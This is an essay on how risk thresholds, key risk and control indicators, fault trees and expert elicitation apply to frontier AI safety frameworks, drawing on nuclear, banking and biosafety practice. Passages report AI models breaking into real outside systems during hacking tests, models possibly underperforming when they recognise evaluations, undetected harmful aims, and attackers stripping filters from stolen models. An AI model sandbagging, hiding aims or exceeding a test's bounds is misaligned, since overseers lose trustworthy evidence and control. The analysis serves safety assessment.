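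King's argument relies partly on the indicators. The average number of indicators outside the green band each year was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Other evidence suggests that plants have improved. The number of scrams has roughly halved since the early 2000s, and the yearly number of accident precursors has fallen by about 60 percent. But Davis-Besse had green indicators too, so green indicators are weak evidence that inspectors can safely spend less time on problems the indicators don't measure. King's staff acknowledged that the cuts could cause inspectors to miss hidden problems or find precursors later.

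The thresholds may also have become too easy to meet. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025, though that category also takes inspection findings into account. ICAO advises organisations to reconsider indicators that keep giving the same value, because they are unlikely to help managers make decisions. The NRC planned to replace all its indicators but dropped the plan after meetings with the industry, and now reviews them one at a time. It is also ending its separate procedure for verifying the data that owners report, and inspectors will check the data as part of other work.

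The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2026), the industry's trade group, proposed removing the indicator for scrams with complications and an index that estimates how much failures and downtime in safety systems add to core damage frequency. The NRC acknowledged receiving both proposals. Removing the index would weaken the indicator set, because the index is more directly linked to risk than a count of scrams.

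The agency has also changed how inspectors screen problems. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new numerical thresholds and questions meant to make these decisions more consistent. Under King's recommended approach, a problem generally has to have an actual effect on safety before inspectors record it as a finding. Owners must still correct smaller problems. But a reduction in safety margin that leaves the equipment working would count as minor, so early signs of corrosion could go unrecorded until someone shows that the corrosion has damaged a barrier.

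### Events that have never happened

Past performance cannot be used to set alert levels for an event that has never happened. If a laboratory has never caused an outbreak, the average and standard deviation of its past outbreak counts are both zero, so all three alert levels are also zero. The first outbreak would trigger all three alerts, but too late to prevent it.

The Basel test fails for catastrophic risk because it relies on counting exceptions, and there are too few to count. Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 a year, but the true figure is 1 in 1,000. There is a 99 percent chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If the model is right, the chance is 99.99 percent. Ten quiet years are therefore almost no evidence for one figure over the other. At the model's rate, it would take 250,000 years to reach an expected 2.5 catastrophes, the number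 of exceptions expected from a sound bank model in one year.

The NRC's method can work without a catastrophe on record, because it sets alert levels for earlier events that people can count. Suppose a laboratory heats virus samples to kill them before moving them to a less secure room. It wants an alarm when faulty heating adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an outbreak. Its risk model, with invented figures, has three steps:

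- an underheated sample still contains live virus: 1 in 1,000
- a live sample infects a worker: 1 in 100
- the infection starts an outbreak: 1 in 10

Each underheated sample adds 1 in a million to the chance of an outbreak, so the alert level is ten underheated samples a year, which together add 1 in 100,000. Staff can count these samples from the temperature records without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

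The alert level will be wrong if the model's probabilities are wrong. If one underheated sample in ten stays live, rather than one in 1,000, the alert level should fall from ten underheated samples a year to one every ten years. If the original figure for live samples is right but an infected worker has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak, the level should rise from ten a year to 1,000.

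## Thresholds set before safeguards are counted

The laboratory in that example heats its samples because they contain a dangerous virus. Suppose a rule required heating only where the risk of an outbreak was above 1 in 100,000 a year. A laboratory that heated its samples well would fall below that figure, so it could lawfully stop heating them, and the risk would jump. The threshold for requiring heating therefore has to be a pre-mitigation one, which depends on the virus regardless of how well the laboratory handles it. Washington State uses this kind of threshold when it requires an emergency plan for every dam whose failure could threaten life.

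Rating a hazard without its safeguards also shows how bad the result would be if a safeguard failed. It shows how much depends on the safeguards too, which a low residual risk does not show.

### Banks, aircraft software and laboratories

Banks often rate risk both before controls (gross risk) and after them (net risk). Suppose the imaginary bank runs two payment services, and each loses €12 million a year to fraud.

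| Service | Attempted fraud per year | Share the filter stops | Loss per year | Loss in a month without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €240 million | 95% | €12 million | €20 million |
| Second | €15 million | 20% | €12 million | €1.25 million |

In a normal month each service loses €1 million. If its filter broke, the first service would lose €20 million a month, and the second would lose €1.25 million. A board that saw only the net figures would have no reason to check the first service's filter more often than the second's.

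The gross figure can be hard to determine, because no bank has ever operated without controls. An assessor could imagine the bank without its fraud filter, without passwords, or without honest staff. If the assessor leaves out every safeguard, nearly every risk looks enormous and the ratings no longer help set priorities. It helps to specify which safeguards the rating leaves out.

For aircraft software, aviation authorities rely on strict procedures instead of failure probabilities, and they require more rigorous work where a failure would be more severe. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

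A warning, for example, should sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so testers would try a low aircraft with its gear down and a high one with its gear up. Even a skilled team with a spotless record has to run these tests. The scheme does give some credit for the design of the whole system, because designers can sometimes assign a lower level to one component if an independent one would prevent the catastrophe.

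To choose among four levels of containment, biosafety specialists first consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Ebola virus belongs at the highest level, where staff work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. The level also depends on the procedure, since one that sprays fine droplets into the air may need more containment than one that doesn't. A laboratory can't move Ebola to an ordinary bench because it has gone years without an accident.

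A vaccine is a safeguard, so this rating partly depends on safeguards. Counting it is reasonable for a familiar virus, because the vaccine would still be available after a laboratory mistake. It is less reasonable when researchers alter the virus, because the alteration might make the vaccine ineffective. They would have to choose the containment before they knew how dangerous the altered virus was.

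### Tolerance, hazard and safeguards

Campos and colleagues use the risk tolerance to connect the hazard to the safeguards. A KRI threshold marks a level of hazard, and a matching KCI threshold sets how well the safeguards must work once the hazard reaches that level. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third, so a given tolerance and KRI threshold set the minimum KCI threshold that keeps the risk acceptable.

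The simplest version assumes that safeguards stop a fixed share of the harm. If H is the pre-mitigation risk, T the tolerance and s the share stopped, the residual risk is H × (1 − s). Setting this equal to T gives

s = 1 − T ÷ H

Suppose the tolerance for some catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Pre-mitigation risk per year | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% |
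| 1 in 10 | 99.99% |

If the hazard rises tenfold, safeguards can let through only a tenth as large a share of it to keep risk at the tolerated level. For example, if 99 percent effective safeguards are just enough for a hazard of 1 in 1,000, a hazard of 1 in 100 requires 99.9 percent. A developer whose safeguards stayed at 99 percent would be running ten times the tolerated risk.

The equation can also be solved for its other terms. If the best available safeguards stop 99 percent, the developer cannot let the hazard exceed 1 in 1,000. If the hazard is 1 in 100 and the developer goes ahead with those safeguards, it has accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000, whether or not it stated that number. Campos and colleagues think AI developers usually have to limit the hazard. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so the main thing a developer can vary is how capable its models are.

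In practice, a test score has to stand in for the hazard. Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model reaches 60 percent, the developer must keep it at a specified level of security against theft, so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1 percent a year. They concede that linking a score to a probability is still difficult.

The safeguards also need more than one indicator. *Containment* measures keep people from stealing the model and keep the model from escaping, while *deployment* measures, such as filters on requests and answers, limit what users can do with it. Under the criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every KRI threshold should have both a containment threshold and a deployment threshold, stated in words and preferably also in numbers. Suppose a model's filters stop 99.9 percent of the harm,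 but there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that a criminal steals a copy and removes the filters. If the stolen copy then creates the full risk of 1 in 100, theft alone adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 50 times the tolerance.

Campos and colleagues want a third kind of indicator for very capable models, one that gives positive evidence that a model will not cause harm even when it could. One candidate is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can explain accurately. In early 2025, they knew of no method that gave strong assurance of this for large language models.

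A filter can also fail by not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the developer Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are probably much less likely than strangers to want such a weapon. But gaps in coverage matter a great deal when the target is high. If a filter stops 99.9 percent of dangerous requests where it runs, but does not run on 1 percent of traffic, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 1.1 percent of them get through. That is 11 times the rate where the filter runs.

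Stricter filters also have drawbacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a filter that misses very few dangerous requests must also block many harmless ones. He added that the company had spent months trying to reduce these errors, and that some competitors advertised looser biological restrictions to win its customers. A developer under that pressure has a reason to argue that the hazard is lower than it looks.

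### Capability thresholds for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines capability thresholds by abilities that could pose unacceptable risk "absent effective mitigation measures". OpenAI's thresholds fit this description. According to OpenAI, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"
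- plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal

Neither part mentions filters, account checks or whether the public can use the model. OpenAI can therefore rate a model Critical and still argue that its release is safe, but it has to base that argument on the safeguards.

The wording leaves room for dispute, since "many" systems could mean ten or a thousand, and engineers disagree about when a system is hardened. Developers deal with some of this uncertainty by acting before they are sure. Before it released its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its testing of safeguards accordingly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that Anthropic had applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025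 because "clearly ruling out" the relevant risks was no longer possible.

This reverses the burden of proof. A developer that waits for proof of danger may release a dangerous model while the tests are inconclusive. Requiring proof of safety may lead it to spend money on protections that a harmless model doesn't need, but that error usually does much less damage, at least for catastrophic risks. Under this rule, a developer's statement that it could not rule out an ability is only weak evidence that the model has it.

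### A break-in without safeguards

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that bears on the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with a security company and left no deliberate way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password and gave them no other guidance.

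OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

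This comes close to the second part of OpenAI's definition, but the target was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to detect and respond to intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the external machines.

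AISI also disabled the models' own safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. But leaving out the victim's defences makes the hazard look larger than it would be at a company that has them. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, and better tools or a human guide might have improved their results.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. It also expects comparably capable models to be available for download during 2027, because downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to six months. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, so testing a downloadable model without safeguards is close to testing the product itself.

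### Early warnings and intermediate levels

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successors solved it in every run that finished. A warning set at a 20 percent success rate would therefore have gone off at the same time as one set at 90 percent. Measuring partial progress can give more notice. On an earlier, easier network with 32 steps, AISI counted how many each model completed, and that count could have warned of the first full break-in. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts.

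An *early warning threshold* is set below a critical level, so that a model should reach it first. Google DeepMind planned for such warnings in its first framework, in 2024, so that it would notice a model approaching a critical level between rounds of testing. The warnings are meant to gain time, because protection against theft can take much longer to build than the next model. Campos and colleagues also want developers to use the size of a planned training run to predict which thresholds the model is likely to cross, and to prepare the safeguards before training starts.

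A warning threshold of this kind should be crossed while the risk is still low, because it is no use as a warning if the risk is already serious by then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Later, in November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

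There is more disagreement about whether biological thresholds need such levels. Anthropic has one threshold for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2, which it updated in 2026. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but fell short of CB-2. It chose to introduce protections against both dangers anyway.

The argument for intermediate levels starts with the ethical limits on testing. Testers can't ethically check whether a model could guide someone all the way to a working weapon, so they examine separate steps. They need evidence about nearly every step to conclude that the model has crossed the higher threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single step that is missing or uncertain.

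Some invented figures show how strong this bias can be. Suppose making a weapon takes six steps, and a model can help with all of them. Each step has its own test, which detects the ability 90 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

So the testers would wrongly clear this fully capable model almost half the time. If a warning level required success on any four of the six steps, the same model would trigger it 98 percent of the time. That warning level would also flag more models that are not yet dangerous. A model that could help with exactly four steps would trigger it about two times in three, even if the weapon could not be built without the other two.

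Supporters of intermediate levels want to base them on what developers can measure, such as how long novices take to finish laboratory tasks with a model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. They also want developers to commit to a response before seeing the results. At present, a developer can acknowledge worrying evidence, decide that the model is below the threshold, and choose how to respond.

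One objection is that developers already act on uncertainty, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, so the extra levels might add paperwork without adding protection. Trials with novices are also expensive, and the novices may not resemble the people most likely to attempt an attack. A more basic problem is that the levels, like any indicator, are only as good as the assumptions behind them, in this case the list of steps. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure than cyber capabilities. That difficulty is a reason to want earlier warnings, but it also makes them harder to set.

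Intermediate levels seem worth having if the first response is easy to carry out. A developer could agree to run a larger trial or bring in outside testers at the first level, and restrict access further only at a later one. The rule of acting when danger cannot be ruled out is still useful near the highest level. But if it is the only rule, then once a developer cannot rule out the danger for any new model, it requires action every time and no longer shows whether the danger is growing.

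### Low risk from limited capabilities

A low residual risk can come from a weak hazard or from strong safeguards. METR distinguished between the two when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models trustworthy.

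The structure of Anthropic's own argument is consistent with that. Its *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later considers a model with undetected harmful aims across many situations, and rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that phrase means about a 70 percent chance, the safeguards reduce this risk by a little more than a factor of three. The rest of the reassurance has to come from the claims that such a model is improbable or not capable enough to cause that harm.

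Suppose the pre-mitigation risk is 1 in 50,000 a year and the safeguards stop half of it. The residual risk is 1 in 100,000, which equals the tolerance used earlier. If the next model is ten times as hazardous, the safeguards must stop 95 percent of the risk to stay within that tolerance. The developer then has to build much better safeguards or find that the existing ones work better than had been shown. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities therefore needs a fresh assessment for every more capable model, and its date matters as much as its rating. The Next Web notes that Anthropic called the same risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August.

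METR's review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed, so their agreement is a best guess about the July models.

### Testing with and without safeguards

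Developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because neither can replace the other.

| Model | Tasks completed without safeguards | Tasks completed with safeguards | Share the safeguards stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 150 | 1 | 99.3% |

The second model needs far stronger protection against theft, even though the models look equally safe with safeguards on, because a thief who removed its filters would have a tool that completes 150 of the tasks. If a company published only the results from tests without safeguards, readers would learn that the second model is dangerous in principle, but not whether an ordinary user could get it to do anything harmful.

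Tests with and without safeguards also become out of date for different reasons. A new model or better tools can raise the result without safeguards, while a newly discovered way around the filters can suddenly raise the result with them, even if the model has not changed. AISI sometimes examines both, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

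Testers need to state which safeguards they removed, as a bank's assessor should. Filters are separate programs that a company can switch off, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also a safeguard, even though it is part of the model. If the model still refuses half the questions, its score would understate what an attacker could do after undoing that training. A model may also underperform when tested, for instance because it recognises the test and, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns, behaves differently than it would in real use.

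AI developers can measure gross risk, the risk before safeguards, more directly than banks or laboratories can. A developer can switch off a model's filters and test what it does. A bank can only estimate what would happen in a year without controls, and no laboratory would open a flask of Ebola virus outside containment to measure the risk.

Testing models safely without their safeguards takes some care. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The isolation of the test network is the main safeguard left in such a test, so it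 needs its own indicator. A tester could check for an outside connection before every run and stop if there is one. AISI kept internet access off throughout its runs on Zero Energy.

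## From an indicator reading to a probability of catastrophe

A developer that knows its model completes six in ten simulated break-ins still doesn't know how much harm the model is likely to cause. To compare that score with a risk tolerance, the developer needs a risk model that estimates the likely harm from the score. Engineers use established methods to build such risk models, but the estimates are much less certain for AI than for dams or reactors.

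### Fault trees and event trees

In the imaginary town's flood model, the spillway gates had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to open. A *fault tree* is one way to work out such a figure. It starts with the failure and traces it back to combinations of causes. The tree joins causes with AND if they must all occur together, and with OR if any one is enough.

Suppose the gates stay shut if the hoist jams, if the operator doesn't act in time, or if the mains power and the backup generator both fail. The invented figures for a large flood are:

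- the mains power fails (1 in 20) and the generator doesn't start (1 in 100): 1 in 2,000
- the hoist jams: 1 in 5,000
- the operator doesn't act in time: 3 in 10,000

Independent causes joined by AND multiply. For causes joined by OR, the formula is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

which is almost the same as adding them up when they are small. Here the total is 0.0005 + 0.0002 + 0.0003, or 1 in 1,000.

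An *event tree* runs forwards from an event, such as a flood that lifts the reservoir to the alert mark, and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. If the town can evacuate everyone in time in nine breaches out of ten, the branch where evacuation fails after a breach has a probability of one in ten.

| Outcome | Chance in one such flood | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gates open | 99.9% | about 1 in 100 |
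| Gates fail, embankment holds | 0.05% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Breach, town evacuated | 0.045% | 1 in 222,000 |
| Breach, people still in the town | 0.005% | 1 in 2 million |

The fault tree supplies the figure for the first branch of the event tree. It also shows where to spend money. Power failures account for half of all gate failures, so a generator twice as reliable would cut gate failures by a quarter.

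As with the two control channels on an aircraft, multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. If the generator stands in a basement, the storm that cuts the power could also flood the generator, which engineers call a *common cause* failure. The generator's chance of failing during a power cut might then be 1 in 5. The gates would fail in about 1 in 95 floods, and the yearly chance of a flood breach would be about 1 in 19,000, ten times the town's limit.

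### Events that stopped short of an accident

Suppose the mains power fails during a flood, but the generator starts, the gates open, and the town suffers no damage. The engineer can still enter the power failure in the tree as a certainty, keep the other figures the same, and recalculate. The chance of a breach in that flood was about 1 in 190, compared with 1 in 4,000 in a flood when the power stays on.

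The NRC does this for real events at nuclear plants in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. After a plant loses outside power, for example, analysts mark whatever failed as failed in the plant's risk model. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too and let the core melt, which they call the *conditional core damage probability*. For a hidden fault, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

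These results can expose a risk study that is too optimistic. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years of operation produce ten precursors, each with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage. Together they amount to 0.1 expected accidents, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the owners had calculated 1 in a million, they would need to explain why their estimate was 100 times lower. The check is only partly independent, because a risk model still supplies the failure probabilities for the safeguards that didn't fail. It also counts only the events that somebody noticed, and nobody could have analysed the cavity at Davis-Besse before workers found it.

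AI has no comparable record yet. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) accept incident reports as a possible indicator, but consider them too scarce for statistics and possibly uninformative about newer models. They rely on experts instead, as nuclear analysts also do when they lack data.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

In *structured expert elicitation*, specialists estimate a number under rules that limit common errors of judgement. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first answers alone, so that a confident or senior colleague can't pull the others towards one figure. The group then discusses the answers and the reasoning behind them, which often matters because two experts may have had different events in mind. Afterwards each expert revises their answer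 in private, and the organisers combine the revised answers.

For every quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and letting them choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce this.

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which the experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers. An expert gains weight if the true answers fall inside the ranges they give about as often as they claimed, and if those ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. With equal weights, the average is about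 1 in 200. If the first expert did badly on the test and gets a tenth of the weight, the average falls to about 1 in 900.

On questions with known answers, weighting experts by their past performance has generally worked better than weighting them equally, though the advantage shrinks on questions that weren't used to set the weights. This is moderately good evidence for the method, but the test questions need answers that can be checked, so they concern ordinary events. An expert who predicts next year's ransomware payments well may have no special insight into an attack that has never happened.

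### Six steps from a score to yearly harm

Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for instance, that a model with a certain benchmark score makes it 90 percent likely that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied their six-step method to nine kinds of cyber attack. One of these, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, shows how the method works.

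The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possible scenarios, so the team kept only those that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to benefit from AI. In the ransomware scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand money.

Next, the team breaks the risk into four factors: the number of groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. To estimate the chance of success, the team divides an attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting in, moving through the network and encrypting the files. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

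The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI. The team did this from crime reports and industry surveys and had an expert review the result. They assumed ten groups, each making 200 attempts with a 6.4 percent chance of success. The average damage was about $0.8 million, mostly the cost of recovery, since only about 30 percent of victims pay.

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

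As a check, the team calculated how much ransom each group would collect and scaled this up to everyone it thought was working in such groups. The result was about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024.

In the fourth step, the team picked a key risk indicator for each factor. It used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. It rejected most of the alternatives, often because they were multiple-choice tests or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

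The fifth step connects the indicator to the risk. The organisers show experts a benchmark task and ask what value a factor would have if that were the hardest task a model could reliably solve. They repeat the question for harder tasks, which produces a curve relating benchmark score to risk. For ransomware, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round and give reasons for them. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

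Finally, a computer combines the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution of yearly harm. Using one expert per repetition preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor.

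### What the cyber study found

The nine experts covered only the small-business ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. The team also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probabilities were within 6 percent of each other on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

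For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts produced these figures.

| AI available to attackers | Most likely harm per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in late 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is not comparable with the baseline, so the apparent match between them does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies single best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is well above it. The table does show wide uncertainty. With 2025 models, the upper end of the range is about 200 times the lower end, so the near doubling between the rows is small by comparison.

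AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which by itself lowers the average by cutting off high values. Some of the apparent fall is probably an artefact of the method.

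The human experts' estimates also had problems. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as ranking which steps of an attack defenders should work on first.

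### A proposed common limit for cyber attacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same kind of model to look for minimum limits that every AI company could share. At present, a company with a loose threshold can claim to be as careful as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to loosen theirs. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is

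E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from a success.

Anterola and colleagues start from a published estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many losses go unreported. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For example, they assume that large companies face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year, and that half succeed and do $4 million of harm each, for a total of $100 billion. These figures are not independent evidence for the $500 billion estimate, because they were chosen to make the ten types add up to it.

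They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For this type of attack, they assume that AI adds 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000. They set the success rate of those attempts at 60 percent, because the model completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network in six of ten attempts, in a later evaluation than the one that recorded three. The added harm is

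0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The ten types together add $67.9 billion. The acceptable level is set at $1 billion, the amount of damage that California and New York use in defining a catastrophic risk from AI. That is about 1.5 percent of $67.9 billion, so a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about that share of what they would have if the model were open to the public. If cybercrime does only $100 billion of damage a year, the figure is 7.4 percent, and if it does $1 trillion, 0.7 percent.

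Their estimates for different ways of releasing the model are as follows.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, as a download | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
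| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues' estimate that vetting customers is about 120 times as effective as safety filters follows directly from their assumptions. They describe their figures for how much each arrangement reduces access as priors without a source, and their other inputs as illustrative. They also acknowledge that the $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, whereas their total comes mostly from many small crimes.

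The total hardly depends on the indicator. If the model never completed the network in the hacking test, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the added harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other common crimes that the test doesn't measure. By this calculation, a company would have to reduce access to 2 percent of the public level for a model that fails the test, instead of 1.5 percent for one that passes. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above $1 billion.

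Anterola and colleagues base their proposed limit on how often a model completes the whole network, not on these dollar figures. With a fixed computing budget for each attempt, they would require stronger safeguards once the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate is above zero. No model had completed the network before 2026, so they see the first success as a real change in what AI can do. For the interval they chose, a single success is enough to cross the limit, so more attempts make crossing it more likely. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the limit in ten attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance but do not propose one.

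### Why biology got no limit

For biological weapons, the same formula would measure harm in casualties instead of dollars. In cybercrime, analysts can at least observe attacks, break-ins and losses, and use them to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, the success rate of a full attempt is unknown, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate all three, but they have no data to check their estimates against.

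Also, no indicator covers the whole path to an attack. Written tests measure knowledge, and leading models already score close to the maximum on some of them. The practical stages, which depend on materials and hands-on skill, are harder to test. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing the planning and a 1 percent chance of then completing the practical work. Perfect advice on planning would only double the overall chance, from 0.5 to 1 percent. Raising the chance of completing the practical work from 1 to 2 percent would also double the overall chance, and the practical chance could still rise much further.

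Trials with people come closer, but their results are inconclusive. A 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model's help. In Anthropic's trials, people who wrote laboratory protocols with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those who wrote them without it. The figure was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Without published confidence intervals, these differences could all be noise. A model might also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

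Anterola and colleagues describe what a limit would look like without setting one. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The limit would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, AI raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, and the increase came mainly from the practical stages. The estimates for those stages don't exist yet. Leaving the limit unset seems right, because companies and regulators might treat a guess as a measurement once it appeared in a rule.

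### A limit on the speed of AI research

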